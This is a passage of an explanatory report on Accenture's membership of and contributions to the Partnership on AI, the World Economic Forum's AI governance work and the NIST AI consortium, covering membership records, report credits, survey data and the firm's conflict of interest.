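# Accenture in the Partnership on AI and other multistakeholder AI bodies

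## How to judge a company's membership of an AI governance body

Accenture is a consulting and technology services company headquartered in Dublin. Accenture's *Fact Sheet* puts its workforce at about 814,000 people and its revenue at $74.2 billion for the year to 31 August 2026. It has more than 9,000 clients, including every G7 government and about three quarters of the Fortune Global 500, a ranking of the world's largest companies by revenue.

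Since 2017 Accenture has joined or worked with three organisations that produce guidance on artificial intelligence: the Partnership on AI (PAI), the World Economic Forum, and a consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies often present such memberships as evidence of good conduct. In the headline of its announcement that it had joined PAI, Accenture (2017) said the step "bolsters" its commitment to responsible AI. It may have done so, but membership can mean years of staff time or only a name on a web page, and an outsider needs a way to tell which.

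### What Accenture sells, and why it would join

Accenture's revenue splits almost evenly between consulting and managed services, in which it runs part of a client's business, such as the accounts department or the computer systems. Consulting brought in $36.9 billion in the 2026 financial year and managed services $37.3 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Accenture PLC Earnings*.

In both, the AI that Accenture installs comes mostly from other companies. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, lists Accenture as a partner and named it AI Transformation Partner of the Year for 2026. In March 2026, Accenture expected its work with newer AI and data suppliers, such as OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and the data-analysis company Palantir, to more than double over the coming year, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026). Work involving its ten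 largest technology partners made up more than 60% of revenue in the 2026 financial year, according to AlphaSense. Accenture does build some software itself, but the $0.8 billion it spent on research and development in the 2025 financial year was only a little over 1% of its revenue.

Accenture has little say over how a model is trained, but it helps decide which model a client gets, what data goes into it and who checks the output. It makes these decisions very often. Fairfield (2026), in *Accenture CEO*, reported that more than 400 clients began their first advanced AI work with Accenture in the 2026 financial year. Guidance on how to buy, test and monitor AI systems is therefore relevant to Accenture even where guidance on training them is not.

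Accenture's stated reasons for joining PAI were public-spirited. It promised to contribute research and to help with problems such as health, education and economic opportunity. One of its executives, Nicola Morini, added a more practical aim, which was to extend the company's existing collaboration with "industry peers and ecosystem partners". (An "ecosystem partner", in Accenture's vocabulary, is a technology company whose products it helps clients to use. Microsoft is one, and Microsoft also helped to found PAI.)

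Accenture's own statements suggest commercial reasons for joining these bodies. In its *2025 Irish Statutory Accounts*, the directors warned that changing rules and industry standards for AI could force the company to spend heavily on altering its services, and that failing to address concerns about responsible use could damage its reputation. Membership of a body that drafts standards gives Accenture early notice of changes and some protection for its reputation. It could also help Accenture win business. In a 2024 release, the company said it was expanding its capability to "assess, design, implement, scale and monitor AI systems", and a firm that helped write the guidance is well placed to charge clients for help in following it.

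It is a fairly safe inference that Accenture joined because of those risks and products. Those business reasons don't count against it, but they make joining weak evidence of anything else, since a firm that intended to do no work at all would have had most of the same reasons.

### What a multistakeholder body is

A multistakeholder body is an organisation in which companies, civil society groups, academics and sometimes governments work on shared rules or advice. Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters*, for example, described the organisation's community as one of technology developers, researchers, advocates and organisations that represent affected people. "Multistakeholder" refers only to who takes part. The three bodies relevant here differ a good deal in how much weight each participant has and whether anyone must obey the result.

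PAI is a US nonprofit. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016 to conduct research and recommend best practices, as Fortune (2016) reported, and Apple joined them soon afterwards. It has its own staff and a board on which companies and nonprofits hold equal numbers of seats, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. It publishes reports, guidelines and toolkits but cannot make anyone follow them. Some official documents do cite its work. For example, a NIST report cited its study of how developers document their models after release, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

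The World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that runs the annual Davos meeting, gets much of its income from member companies. Its AI Governance Alliance brings those companies together with governments, academics and civil society. The Forum publishes non-binding reports, some with a consulting firm as "knowledge partner", which means the firm supplies staff and research and is credited for it.

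NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical guidance. It set up its AI consortium to involve outside organisations in measuring and testing AI, and most of them join by signing a research contract with the agency. NIST is not a regulator, so its AI guidance is voluntary unless a law, another agency or a contract makes it compulsory. Contract requirements matter to a government supplier such as Accenture, whose US federal business brought in about 8% of its revenue, or roughly $5.6 billion, in the 2025 financial year.

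Membership of an AI governance body differs from a bilateral research affiliation, such as the one Stanford HAI (2022), the university's institute for human-centred AI, announced with Accenture. In a bilateral affiliation, one company supports one institution's research, and no wider group of members has to agree on guidance.

### Five checks, in order

Five questions help to judge a company's membership. Is the company on a dated member list? Did its staff attend meetings or join a group? Does a publication credit it? Did it chair, write or pay for the work? Did it change its own practice as a result?

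The five checks run from the least demanding form of involvement to the most demanding, and evidence tends to be scarcer for the later ones. A company can fail an early check and pass a later one, so all five are worth doing.

**The member list.** The best document is a dated list published by the body itself, such as the list of Partners (member organisations) in the annual report of the Partnership on AI (PAI). An undated web page is much weaker evidence. In 2025, PAI's online index of industry organisations still had an entry for The New York Times, posted four years earlier, but the newspaper does not appear among the Partners in that year's annual report. Details in the text can sometimes help to date a page. The World Economic Forum's online profile of Accenture includes revenue for the year to August 2026, which Accenture announced on 1 October, so somebody has revised the profile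 since then. That only dates the description of the company, and the relationship may be older or less active than the recent figures suggest.

A missing name doesn't prove that a company has left, either. The same annual report quotes Paula Goldman, chief ethical and humane use officer of the software company Salesforce, speaking warmly about "our collaboration" within PAI's steering committee on business uses of AI, yet Salesforce is not on the report's list of Partners. Either PAI left it out by accident or a company can work on that committee without being a Partner, and it is unclear from the report which. A company may also have joined after PAI compiled the list. That is probably why the 2025 list doesn't include the law firm DLA Piper and four other organisations, which PAI welcomed as it approached its tenth anniversary.

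A group's roster, its minutes or a charter that lists names would show whether a company sent anyone. The usual mistake is to accept a press release instead. Accenture promised to "dedicate people and resources" to PAI on the day it announced its membership in 2017, before there was any work to report. Such a promise is mainly useful for holding the company to account later.

A company's absence from public documents is also weak evidence that it was inactive. When PAI announced its first three working groups, which research a topic and draft guidance on it, it said they had more than 150 members in total but named only the two co-chairs of each group.

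**Credit in a publication.** The evidence for this is the publication's own author list and acknowledgements, not a company's announcement about it. Authors often thank people who read a draft or gave an interview, so a name in the acknowledgements is not proof that someone co-wrote the publication or endorsed its conclusions. A company that isn't credited may still have contributed. PAI's stated principle is that Partners "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate", and a body that works this way will tend to publish under its own name without identifying each contribution. That may be a good way to keep any one company from taking over, but it also makes it hard to give any one company credit.

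**Chairing, writing or funding.** A charter normally names the chairs, and a title page normally lists the writers. Funding is harder to trace. A body may publish a list of funders, but a US charity's public tax return generally omits donors' names. PAI expects an annual contribution from every for-profit Partner, so a payment is evidence only that the company joined. PAI also treats its main corporate funding as general support, which a donor cannot reserve for a particular project. Corporate money made up 53% of PAI's revenue in 2025. That is a fair reason to ask how independent PAI is of companies in general, but it can't show that any one company shaped a given report.

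Chairing a group is better evidence because it ties a named person to a defined piece of work, but it doesn't show whether that person set the group's direction or just ran its meetings.

The most important check is whether membership changed the company's practice, but it is also the check that companies least often give outsiders the means to apply. The best evidence would be copies of a company policy from before and after the change, a statement that the body's guidance prompted it, and an outside check that staff follow the new version. Weaker evidence can still help. Eighteen organisations that support PAI's guidance on AI-generated media, including Google, have submitted case studies for PAI to publish and analyse. The organisations describe their own conduct, so the case studies deserve some suspicion, but they at least connect a practice to a specific piece of guidance.

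Matching dates do not show that membership led a company to reform, though people often make that inference. Accenture joined PAI in 2017. IMD, a Swiss business school, has written that Accenture has given priority to ethical AI since that year, put responsible AI into its code of business ethics, and launched a company-wide programme in 2022 to track its AI systems and assess their risks. IMD's account does not link these steps to membership, and a company worried about regulation and its reputation might have taken them without joining anything. The link is even harder to establish because anyone can read PAI's guidance for free and follow it without joining, while Partners can ignore it.

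### The checks applied to McKinsey

McKinsey & Company, another large consulting firm, is a good test case. Partnership on AI named it among 22 new Partners in an undated announcement. Another of the 22, the nonprofit research institute Data & Society (2017), dated its own notice of joining 16 May 2017, which places McKinsey's entry in the same month. McKinsey therefore passes the first check for 2017, but it is missing from the 2025 list of Partners. It most likely left in between, though the case of Salesforce is a reason not to be certain.

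There is good evidence that its people took part. Michael Chui, a partner at McKinsey in the ordinary consulting-firm sense, co-chaired PAI's working group on AI, labour and the economy with Elonnai Hickok of the Centre for Internet and Society, a nonprofit. The group's task was to explore how to limit the disruption that AI might cause to workers and labour markets. PAI credited Chui by name when it published the group's charter, so this is a documented role in a definite piece of work, and far stronger than a line in a press release. (A looser sort of evidence also exists. James Manyika, then director of McKinsey's research arm, attended a PAI board retreat in Chicago around the time the firm joined. But he went as an invited guest, like the journalist Julia Angwin, and a guest's visit doesn't show what a member organisation contributed.)

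There is less evidence after that. PAI attributed the charters to "the members and leadership of the groups", so it is impossible to tell what Chui wrote or argued against. If the present rules applied then, McKinsey, as a business, would have owed PAI an annual contribution, but that money would not have been specifically for this group. PAI's announcements don't show whether having a partner co-chair the group changed what McKinsey told its clients about automation and jobs, which only McKinsey's own documents or its clients could confirm.

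## Accenture in the Partnership on AI

Accenture was an early corporate member of PAI but not a founder. Eight businesses, including Intel and Sony, joined the founding companies in May 2017, according to TechRepublic's *22 companies join Partnership on AI* (2017). Accenture was in the next group, announced in October 2017, which added 21 new Partners to the existing 32. Seventeen of the 21 were nonprofits or academic institutions, such as Amnesty International and the Oxford Internet Institute. The four companies were Accenture, the chipmaker NVIDIA, and two smaller AI developers, Affectiva and Element AI.

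In the same announcement, PAI introduced its first executive director, Terah Lyons, and said its board and Partners would meet in Berlin the following week to begin work on its goals. In *The Partnership on AI* (2018), Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist who represented the Association for Computing Machinery at PAI, traced PAI's first three working groups to the Berlin discussions and to later surveys of the members. Accenture was therefore a Partner in time to influence what PAI worked on first, although it had no board seat, unlike the founding companies.

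In its release of 19 October 2017, Accenture promised people, resources and research in areas including responsible AI, but it specified no headcount, budget, project or deadline. A promise this vague is hard to break, but keeping it should still have left some evidence, such as an Accenture employee in a working group or research bearing the company's name.

### What PAI asks of a Partner

Under the Partnership on AI's current published rules, an organisation can apply to join at any time of year, the board must approve every application, and only companies owe the annual contribution. The terms that Accenture accepted in 2017 may have differed, but probably not by much, because an earlier version of the rules on PAI's old website has the same requirements. That version still refers to Meta as Facebook, which suggests that PAI wrote it before the company changed its name in October 2021.

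The published rules don't include the size of the contribution, but it can't have been a large expense for Accenture. PAI expected to take in about $8.1 million in total in 2019, according to its *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020), which is roughly 1% of what Accenture spent on research and development in its 2025 financial year. Corporate money matters far more to PAI. Companies supplied 80% of its revenue in 2024, according to its *Principles to Practice* (2025), a much larger share than in 2025.

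A company can also pay for something specific on top of its general contribution. In 2019, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind agreed to fund a PAI research fellowship on diversity and inclusion in AI. Outsiders can trace a contribution like that to one company. PAI's reports for 2019 and 2020 mention no similar contribution from Accenture.

Partnership on AI's *Our Partners* lists several ways for a Partner to take part besides paying. It can attend PAI's meetings, help PAI's researchers develop guidance, or put someone on a steering committee, a group of experts who guide one area of PAI's work. It can also try out PAI's recommendations in its own organisation and help educate the public and policymakers. PAI presents these as options and sets no minimum for any of them, so under the published terms a company that paid every year but did none of them would still be a Partner.

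An active Partner doesn't control the results of PAI's projects. Even PAI's directors approve only the overall research strategy and have no say over what an individual project concludes. At most, Accenture could have argued its case in a group and persuaded the others.

### The working groups of 2018

Any substantial work Accenture's staff did for PAI in the early years was most likely in a working group. Partnership on AI's *"AI, Labor, and the Economy" Working Group launches in New York City* describes these groups as the "primary means" by which PAI brought its members together. PAI launched three, with more than 150 people in all.

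The labour group came first. Its members, from more than 25 organisations, met in New York for a day of planning led by Elonnai Hickok and McKinsey's Michael Chui. The group on fair, transparent and accountable AI began with 70 members, according to Partnership on AI's *"Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI" Working Group launches in London*. Edward Felten of Princeton University and Verity Harding of DeepMind led it. The remaining group dealt with AI in settings where failure could endanger people. Its co-chairs were Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft, which hosted the group's first meeting, according to Partnership on AI's *"Safety-Critical AI" Working Group launches in San Francisco*.

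None of the six co-chairs came from Accenture. McKinsey was represented among them, which suggests that PAI opened these roles to consulting firms as well as companies that develop AI.

The fairness group was the closest match to what Accenture had promised, since "fair", "accountable" and "transparent" are three of the five qualities in the company's own definition of responsible AI. By August 2018 the group had met twice, in London and at Princeton, and Heer, who belonged to it, described four projects:

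- **Papers** would produce three introductions for Partner organisations, one each on fairness, transparency and accountability.
- **Case Studies** would collect examples of how organisations had dealt with these problems, along with a framework for analysing them.
- **Grand Challenges** would set up contests on the same issues or endorse existing ones.
- **Diverse Voices** would look for ways to bring under-represented communities into technology policy, and would advise companies on how to reach them.

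The last project was a response to the many companies that wanted to deploy AI ethically but didn't know how. Accenture sells advice on this, so it could both contribute to the group and benefit from it, but Heer named only the co-chairs.

Accenture quite likely had somebody in at least one of the three groups. PAI had a little over 70 Partners in 2018, so 150 members is an average of about two per Partner. But only about a third of the Partners joined the labour group, and some may have sent several people while others sent none. PAI mentioned "professional service organizations" among the participants, a description that fits Accenture and McKinsey equally well.

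### Rumman Chowdhury's part in PAI

Rumman Chowdhury is the best lead on an individual participant. As Accenture's global lead for responsible AI, Chowdhury directed the design of its Fairness Tool, software for finding and reducing bias in AI systems. *Dr Rumman Chowdhury*, a short biography from the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance, says that Chowdhury "actively participates" in PAI, and the Knowledge Graph Conference's *Rumman Chowdhury* contains the same sentence word for word. The two biographies almost certainly share one source, quite possibly written by Chowdhury, so they count as one piece of evidence.

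The two biographies aren't strong evidence. Neither gives a working group, role or date for Chowdhury's PAI activity. The Oxford version also describes the activity in the present tense, although it dates from after Chowdhury had left Accenture to run Parity, a company that audits algorithms. Chowdhury may have begun the activity as Accenture's representative, which would be natural given the job, or may have taken part independently. Even if Chowdhury began as Accenture's representative, it is unknown whether Chowdhury wrote or shaped anything that PAI published.

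### Credits in PAI's publications

The labour group's case studies offer little evidence of Accenture's involvement. PAI's *AI, Labor, and Economy Case Study Compendium Synthesis* attributes the work to the group collectively and warns readers not to take it as the view of any one organisation. The web edition, *AI, Labor, and the Economy Case Study Compendium*, lists its author as "PAI Staff". PAI's *Framework for Promoting Workforce Well-being in the AI-Integrated Workplace* singles out five people for their input, including Hickok and Christina Colclough of the union federation UNI Global Union, but does not identify any of the five as Accenture staff.

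It is unclear whether Accenture took part in three other PAI projects, because PAI's annual reports describe them without listing participants. In February 2020, while Accenture was a Partner, PAI held a one-day workshop on explainable AI, meaning methods for showing why a system produced a given result. Developers, designers, policymakers and lawyers discussed the subject in groups of five or six. PAI also runs ABOUT ML, a project on how developers should document machine-learning systems. In 2023 it issued guidance on releasing large general-purpose models safely, with help from more than 50 experts and model providers, according to Partnership on AI's *Meeting the Moment* (2024). Accenture's staff could still appear in the acknowledgements of the projects' own documents.

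Accenture almost certainly never signed up as a formal supporter of PAI's guidance on AI-generated media. PAI requires every supporter to write a case study on how it applied the recommendations, and none of the 16 published by the end of 2024 came from Accenture. They came from organisations such as Adobe, the BBC and TikTok, and the last three were from Google and two nonprofits, Meedan and Code for Africa. Accenture may still have been one of the more than 50 organisations that helped to develop the guidance.

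PAI often credits companies for their contributions, which makes Accenture's absence more significant. *Creating Impact Through Community* (Partnership on AI, 2021) lists seven Partners, including IBM, Intel and OpenAI, whose staff attended the workshops for PAI's 2021 recommendations on the treatment of people who label data for AI systems. PAI also published a paper on privacy jointly with Apple. Its reports for 2019 and 2020 included tributes from people at Amazon, Sony and several nonprofits, but none from anyone at Accenture. PAI had room for only a few examples each year, so it could easily have left out a modest contribution from Accenture, though it probably would have mentioned a major one.

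Accenture's most surprising absence is from the steering committee that PAI set up in 2025 on how businesses can adopt AI responsibly, which is close to what Accenture does. The eleven inaugural members PAI named included people from Salesforce, Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase. PAI's *Enterprise AI* reports that the committee has since grown to fifteen, with members from Google, Microsoft and Adobe. Nobody from Accenture is on either list, but by then the company had also disappeared from PAI's list of Partners.

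### How long Accenture stayed

Accenture remained a Partner for more than three years. It was one of 23 companies listed in PAI's 2019 report, dated 30 January 2020, and one of 17 on the list PAI published in February 2021. Companies that dropped off between the two lists include Salesforce, PayPal, the Chinese technology company Baidu and another professional services firm, Ernst & Young. Of the four companies that joined in October 2017, only Accenture and Affectiva were still listed in February 2021. Element AI had dropped off since the 2019 report, and NVIDIA was already missing from that report.

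Accenture is not on the list for 2023, which the Partnership on AI (PAI) published in March 2024, or on the lists for 2024 and 2025. The 2023 omission is unlikely to be accidental, because PAI counted 19 industry Partners that year and the list has 19 names. McKinsey is on the 2023 list but not the 2024 list.

Accenture probably left between February 2021 and early 2024. Neither Accenture nor PAI appears to have announced a departure or given a reason for one. PAI's report for 2021, which shows the Partners as logos, and *PAI's 2022 Annual Report* (2023) might narrow the date. PAI had 15 industry Partners in the 2021 report, two fewer than a year earlier, but companies were joining as well as leaving, so the total doesn't show which ones left.

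An undated list on the Partnership on AI's old website omits Accenture, which is weak evidence that the company left early. PAI probably compiled the list after February 2021, because it uses the names Sama and Technovation, while the February list still has those organisations' old names, Samasource and Iridescent. But the undated list also omits Google and Facebook, which were on PAI's lists before and after, so it can't establish that Accenture had left.

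Accenture could also have rejoined PAI, though neither organisation appears to have announced it. PAI had 142 Partners by June 2026, more than in any of its earlier annual counts, but the total doesn't show whether Accenture was among them.

### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from PAI in October 2020 after about a year as a Partner, while Accenture was still a Partner. In its published letter to PAI's leaders, it gave an inside account of whether membership changed how companies behaved.

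Access Now had hoped to use PAI to influence corporate behaviour. It wrote that it had seen no evidence of PAI changing "the attitude of member companies" or getting those companies to consult civil society systematically. It also said that civil society's role in PAI was shrinking.

Access Now also complained that PAI's guidance was of little use to it because the Partners disagreed so widely. It wanted companies to assess the effects of their systems on human rights and governments to ban some technologies outright, such as facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. It saw no way to bring PAI's work into line with those positions. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) took the letter to mean that PAI was unlikely ever to support a ban on facial recognition.

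The disagreement over bans is weak evidence about PAI's effect on companies, and it was predictable. Access Now had already argued in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were not enough without binding safeguards. Its remark about the companies' attitudes deserves more weight because, as a participant, it had a chance to watch them at work, but this is still one organisation's impression after one year. Access Now also named no company, so Accenture may have been better or worse than the rest.

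Like Access Now, Amnesty International and UNI Global Union were critics of corporate power that left PAI. Amnesty had joined together with Accenture. Both groups disappeared from PAI's list of Partners between January 2020 and February 2021. The list doesn't include reasons, and theirs may have been quite different from Access Now's. Nonprofits still made up 52 of the 98 Partners in 2021, so if civil society's role was shrinking, that was due more to a loss of influence than to a drop in membership.

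PAI has since described changes of the kind Access Now had looked for. In 2021 it revised its process to give Partners more ways to take part, though it did not connect this with the resignation. In its report for 2023, PAI cited a change in practice by OpenAI, which committed to follow PAI's guidelines on data workers while developing GPT-4. The case studies on AI-generated media are further examples. PAI chose all of these examples itself, and none involves Accenture.

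## Accenture's work with the World Economic Forum on AI governance

Accenture's work for the World Economic Forum is much easier to trace than its work for PAI, because the Forum's reports name their writers and the writers' employers. Accenture staff made up most of the core team on at least three Forum reports on AI governance, a far larger role than anyone can show the firm had in PAI. But this means that a firm that sells advice on responsible AI has also been writing the guidance on it.

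### How the Forum organises its AI work

The World Economic Forum launched its AI Governance Alliance in June 2023 and now calls it the AI Global Alliance, as in *About the AI Global Alliance*. The Alliance's three original working groups covered safe systems, responsible applications, and "resilient governance and regulation". IBM and Accenture were its knowledge partners, according to *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance*, a notice from the Technical University of Munich. The Alliance has since grown to seven tracks and more than 1,200 individual members, according to the Forum's *AI Global Alliance*.

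Accenture has done its governance work in the group on governance and regulation. The World Economic Forum's *Resilient AI Governance and Regulation* says that group has more than 120 people. They contribute ideas and feedback, but a much smaller team writes the reports, and Accenture has contributed mostly to that team.

The reports' credits show that Accenture, as knowledge partner, provided survey data and lent staff, several of whom also held the title of Project Fellow at the Forum or the Alliance. Accenture probably also influenced the choice of subject. In a conversation that Accenture published in 2024, Cathy Li, who leads the Forum's AI work, said the Forum was "in the scoping phase again with Accenture" for a project on how companies govern AI. That project was almost certainly the responsible AI playbook that the Forum published in 2025.

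In return, Accenture gets its name on the cover, and its chief responsible AI officer, Arnab Chakraborty, co-signed the forewords of two reports with Li. Accenture also promotes the governance papers on its website. Access to the working group's members may be worth more than the publicity. They include officials from Japan, Switzerland and Singapore, and senior staff of companies such as Volkswagen and Visa, many of which are the kind of organisation Accenture has or wants as a client.

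Accenture is also a "Strategic Partner" of the Forum, which Accenture says involves joint projects and taking part in the Annual Meeting. Some of the joint work has little to do with AI governance, such as a report on economic competitiveness in 2030 that the Forum lists on its page about the company.

### The reports that credit Accenture

Three reports on AI governance credit Accenture on the cover and name its staff among the contributors:

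- **January 2024.** The World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance* (2024) compares countries' approaches to regulating AI and argues for more international cooperation and a larger role for developing countries. All six Project Fellows on the paper were Accenture employees, and they worked with three people from the Forum.
- **October 2024.** The World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024) advises governments to check what existing law already covers, involve other groups in governance, and prepare for later developments. Accenture supplied two of the three lead authors and nine of the eleven people on the core team.
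- **September 2025.** The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), the playbook, advises both companies and governments on putting responsible AI into practice. Accenture again supplied two of the three lead authors, and nine of the thirteen people on the core team.

The January paper was one of three in a series. When the series came out, the World Economic Forum (2024) quoted IBM's vice-chairman, Gary Cohn, calling IBM "the knowledge partner for this paper series". Accenture should therefore get credit for the governance paper but not for the whole series.

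Accenture has also worked on Forum reports about AI adoption, which mainly cover how companies can get value from AI. They include the World Economic Forum's *AI in Action* (2025) and *Proof over Promise* (2026), the latter of which presents examples of successful projects. A third report, from March 2026, draws on input from more than 450 executives, according to Lewis Silkin's *Organisational transformation in the age of AI* (2026). It overlaps with governance because its five principles include human accountability and transparency, but its subject is how to reorganise a company around AI. These reports are evidence that Accenture is active in the Forum, but they add little to its record on governance.

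The playbook is the latest governance report that clearly credits Accenture. Two months later, the Forum published a report on how to evaluate and govern AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its partner was Capgemini, a competing consulting firm, according to the World Economic Forum's *Our Reports*. Accenture may also have worked on a May 2026 playbook about agents, which the Alliance's timeline lists without naming a partner.

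### How the team wrote the playbook

The 2025 playbook gives companies the most direct advice of the three. Its lead authors were Rafi Lazerson and Manal Siddiqui, both from Accenture's responsible AI practice, and Karla Yee Amezaga of the Forum. The core team included seven other Accenture people, two of whom, Andrew Levy and Charlie Moskowitz, worked in government relations. The acknowledgements name ten more Accenture employees.

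The World Economic Forum also lists about 110 working group members. They come from Accenture's competitors (PwC and EY), AI developers (Microsoft and Cohere), AI safety organisations (the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research) and civil liberties groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. The team combined their feedback with published research, expert interviews and two workshops. The Japanese government co-hosted the first workshop, in Kigali, on voluntary codes of conduct for AI. The second, in San Francisco, covered obstacles to sharing data.

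The consultation was wide, but the credits don't show who drafted which passage, what the members objected to or whether the team changed anything as a result. The playbook also carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily those of the people and organisations listed.

### The survey behind it

The playbook's case that companies need help rests mostly on a survey by Accenture and Stanford HAI. It covered 1,500 companies in 2025, of which 500 were in North America, 500 in Europe, 318 in Asia Pacific, 104 in Latin America, and 78 in Africa and the Middle East. The playbook gives no breakdown by country, but the 2024 round covered 22 countries, according to Accenture. The researchers left out companies that had no strategy for adopting AI, and sorted the rest into four stages of maturity:

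| Stage | State of the company's responsible AI work | 2024 (1,000 companies) | 2025 (1,500 companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc efforts | 8% | 14% |
| 2 | A strategy exists, but little of it is in practice | 78% | 67% |
| 3 | Systematic measures, but weak at anticipating risks | 14% | 19% |
| 4 | Fully in operation, anticipating risks across suppliers and partners | 0% | Less than 1% |

In the text, the World Economic Forum highlights the growth of stage 3 but doesn't discuss the slightly larger growth of the lowest stage, from 8% to 14% of companies. The sample was 50% larger in 2025, so both changes may partly reflect which companies took part.

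The finding that fewer than 1% of companies have fully put responsible AI into operation depends heavily on the researchers' threshold. Reaching stage 4 is demanding because a company must anticipate risks throughout its supply chain and actively involve outsiders. The method comes from a 2024 Accenture report, and the academic paper on the 2025 data had not yet appeared when the playbook came out.

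Some of the regional results are also odd. The share of companies that reached stage 3 was about twice as high in Latin America (29%) as in North America (14%). The difference could be real, but the Latin American sample is small, and companies in different regions may judge themselves by different standards. The playbook lists companies' tendency to overestimate their own maturity as an obstacle, so the survey may also overstate how mature companies are.

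These doubts matter because the figures have spread beyond the report. The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, a preview of a digital summit in Tallinn, reported them as the findings of a World Economic Forum report, though Accenture helped produce them and is paid to solve the problem they describe.

### What the playbook recommends

The playbook has nine "plays", each with one set of actions for companies and another for governments. The plays fall into three groups:

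- **Strategy.** Companies should make responsible AI part of their business strategy, with support from the board. They should also control the quality and use of their data, and plan for changes in technology and law.
- **Governance.** A senior leader should have AI governance as a main responsibility, and the staff who build a system should not be the ones who check it. Companies should keep an inventory of their AI uses, assess the risks of each in context, and decide in advance which incidents they will report.
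- **Development and use.** Design teams should plan for failure and involve users. Companies should use software to monitor their AI systems, keep enough human oversight, and train all their staff.

The playbook advises governments to make their rules clearer and more compatible with those of other countries, and to test policies on a small scale. It also advises them to reward good practice, for example by favouring responsible suppliers in public purchasing. It mostly recommends incentives rather than compulsion, but says compulsory reporting may sometimes be necessary because voluntary schemes attract too few companies.

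Evidence that the playbook has circulated is easier to find than evidence that anyone has acted on it. The technology services company NTT DATA hosts a copy, but its chief data and AI officer was in the working group. The World Economic Forum's *Research reveals 9 essential plays to govern AI responsibly in a multipolar world* (2025) has a section on reactions to the playbook's "value and impact", which quotes Li, who co-signed the foreword. The playbook's ten case studies aren't evidence of uptake either, because organisations such as Telefónica and IKEA had started the work described before the playbook existed.

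### The conflict of interest

Accenture has an obvious conflict of interest in this work. The argument below is an inference from the reports' credits and Accenture's business, not the finding of an outside critic:

1. Accenture's staff write much of the Forum's guidance on AI governance.
2. Accenture sells help in following that kind of guidance.
3. People tend to recommend what their employer is good at selling, even when they don't intend to.
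4. The other contributors don't fully correct for this tendency.
5. The guidance therefore probably calls for more outside help than a neutral author would have recommended.

The authorship and the sales are facts. The tendency is plausible, but it is a generalisation about people rather than evidence about these authors, and outsiders can't see how much the other contributors corrected.

The Forum's own papers raise more general versions of the worry, in passages that are not about Accenture. Its January 2024 paper mentions criticism that technical standards can shift regulatory power from governments to private companies. Its October paper notes that the public may fear "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over its regulators, and suggests that governments require research collaborations to disclose how far industry took part. The Forum does much of this itself by listing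 contributors with their employers. The playbook also tells governments to prevent any one group from having "outsized influence" over what counts as a risk, although one company supplied most of the playbook's core team.

Parts of the playbook favour Accenture. One of its six case studies about companies features an Accenture product, the Trusted Agent Huddle, which is meant to let AI agents from different suppliers work together securely. According to the case study, Accenture's marketing operation used AI agents to cut the steps in planning a campaign by 67% and the time to a first draft by 90%. These figures measure speed, which is strange evidence for a product in a guide to responsibility. The case study concludes that companies will need tools "like the Trusted Agent Huddle".

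The playbook also advises companies to upgrade old systems to "a modern digital core". This resembles the wording of *Accenture*, the company's profile on the World Economic Forum's website, which describes Accenture's business as helping clients to "build their digital core". The playbook cites a study by Accenture and Amazon's cloud business, both of which sell AI services, to support its claim that responsible AI improves product quality and helps to win contracts.

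The recommendations themselves are weaker evidence of bias. A consultant could charge for regular maturity assessments, tailored risk frameworks and company-wide training, but none of the nine plays recommends hiring one. A neutral author would very likely also have advised companies to put somebody in charge and keep a list of their AI systems. Several recommendations would reduce the need for paid advice, such as free public collections of tools and case studies, and official guides that show how one country's framework matches another's. Consultants profit from conflicting national rules, yet the playbook repeatedly calls on governments to reduce the conflicts. It also recommends that companies examine outside AI suppliers such as Accenture more strictly.

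Accenture's defenders can say that a firm with thousands of clients knows where responsible AI fails in practice, and that guidance written without such knowledge would be useless. Chakraborty made a similar point in the conversation with Li, saying that it was up to companies to tell governments "what works, what doesn't work". The playbook's lists of obstacles support this to some extent, because they include problems that people learn about by doing the work, such as purchasing reviews that miss the AI features in ordinary software and human reviewers who can't keep up with the number of proposed AI uses. But the playbook mostly cites published sources for such points, or none, so readers can't tell how much came from Accenture's experience with clients.

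Defenders can also point to the working group, whose members both 2024 papers thank for spending "numerous hours" on feedback to the drafts. The playbook lists that feedback among its sources. Members with no stake in consulting, such as civil liberties groups and academics, had a chance to object to anything self-serving. This is a real safeguard against advice that would benefit Accenture alone, but a weaker one against advice that would benefit consultants in general, because PwC, EY, Infosys and Cognizant were also in the group and sell similar services. The product case study also stayed in the published text, whatever the reviewers thought of it. The Forum could settle much of the question by publishing the working group's comments next to the final text.

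## Accenture in the NIST AI Consortium and US policy consultations

Accenture's role in the NIST consortium is much harder to trace than its work for the World Economic Forum, because NIST names member organisations but not their representatives. Accenture meets the first check, a dated member list, because in February 2024 NIST listed "Accenture LLP", the company's US business, in the first cohort of what was then the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC).

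The cohort had more than 200 members, according to NIST. They included four of Accenture's competitors (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and PAI itself, which Accenture had probably left by then. Accenture was not among the five organisations that NIST marked as provisional members, which suggests that it had finished its paperwork. Membership did not mean that NIST considered an organisation a leader in AI, since the New York Public Library and a seed company, Beck's Superior Hybrids, were also members.

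### How an organisation joins

NIST's current rules date from 2026, and those that Accenture followed may have differed in detail. An organisation now joins in four steps:

1. **Letter of interest.** The applicant tells NIST what role it would play, what expertise it has, and what products, data or other resources it would use. NIST estimates that this takes about five minutes. An applicant that hasn't chosen a project team can enter "UNKNOWN".
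2. **Screening.** NIST checks applicants under its internal procedures. It takes those with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis.
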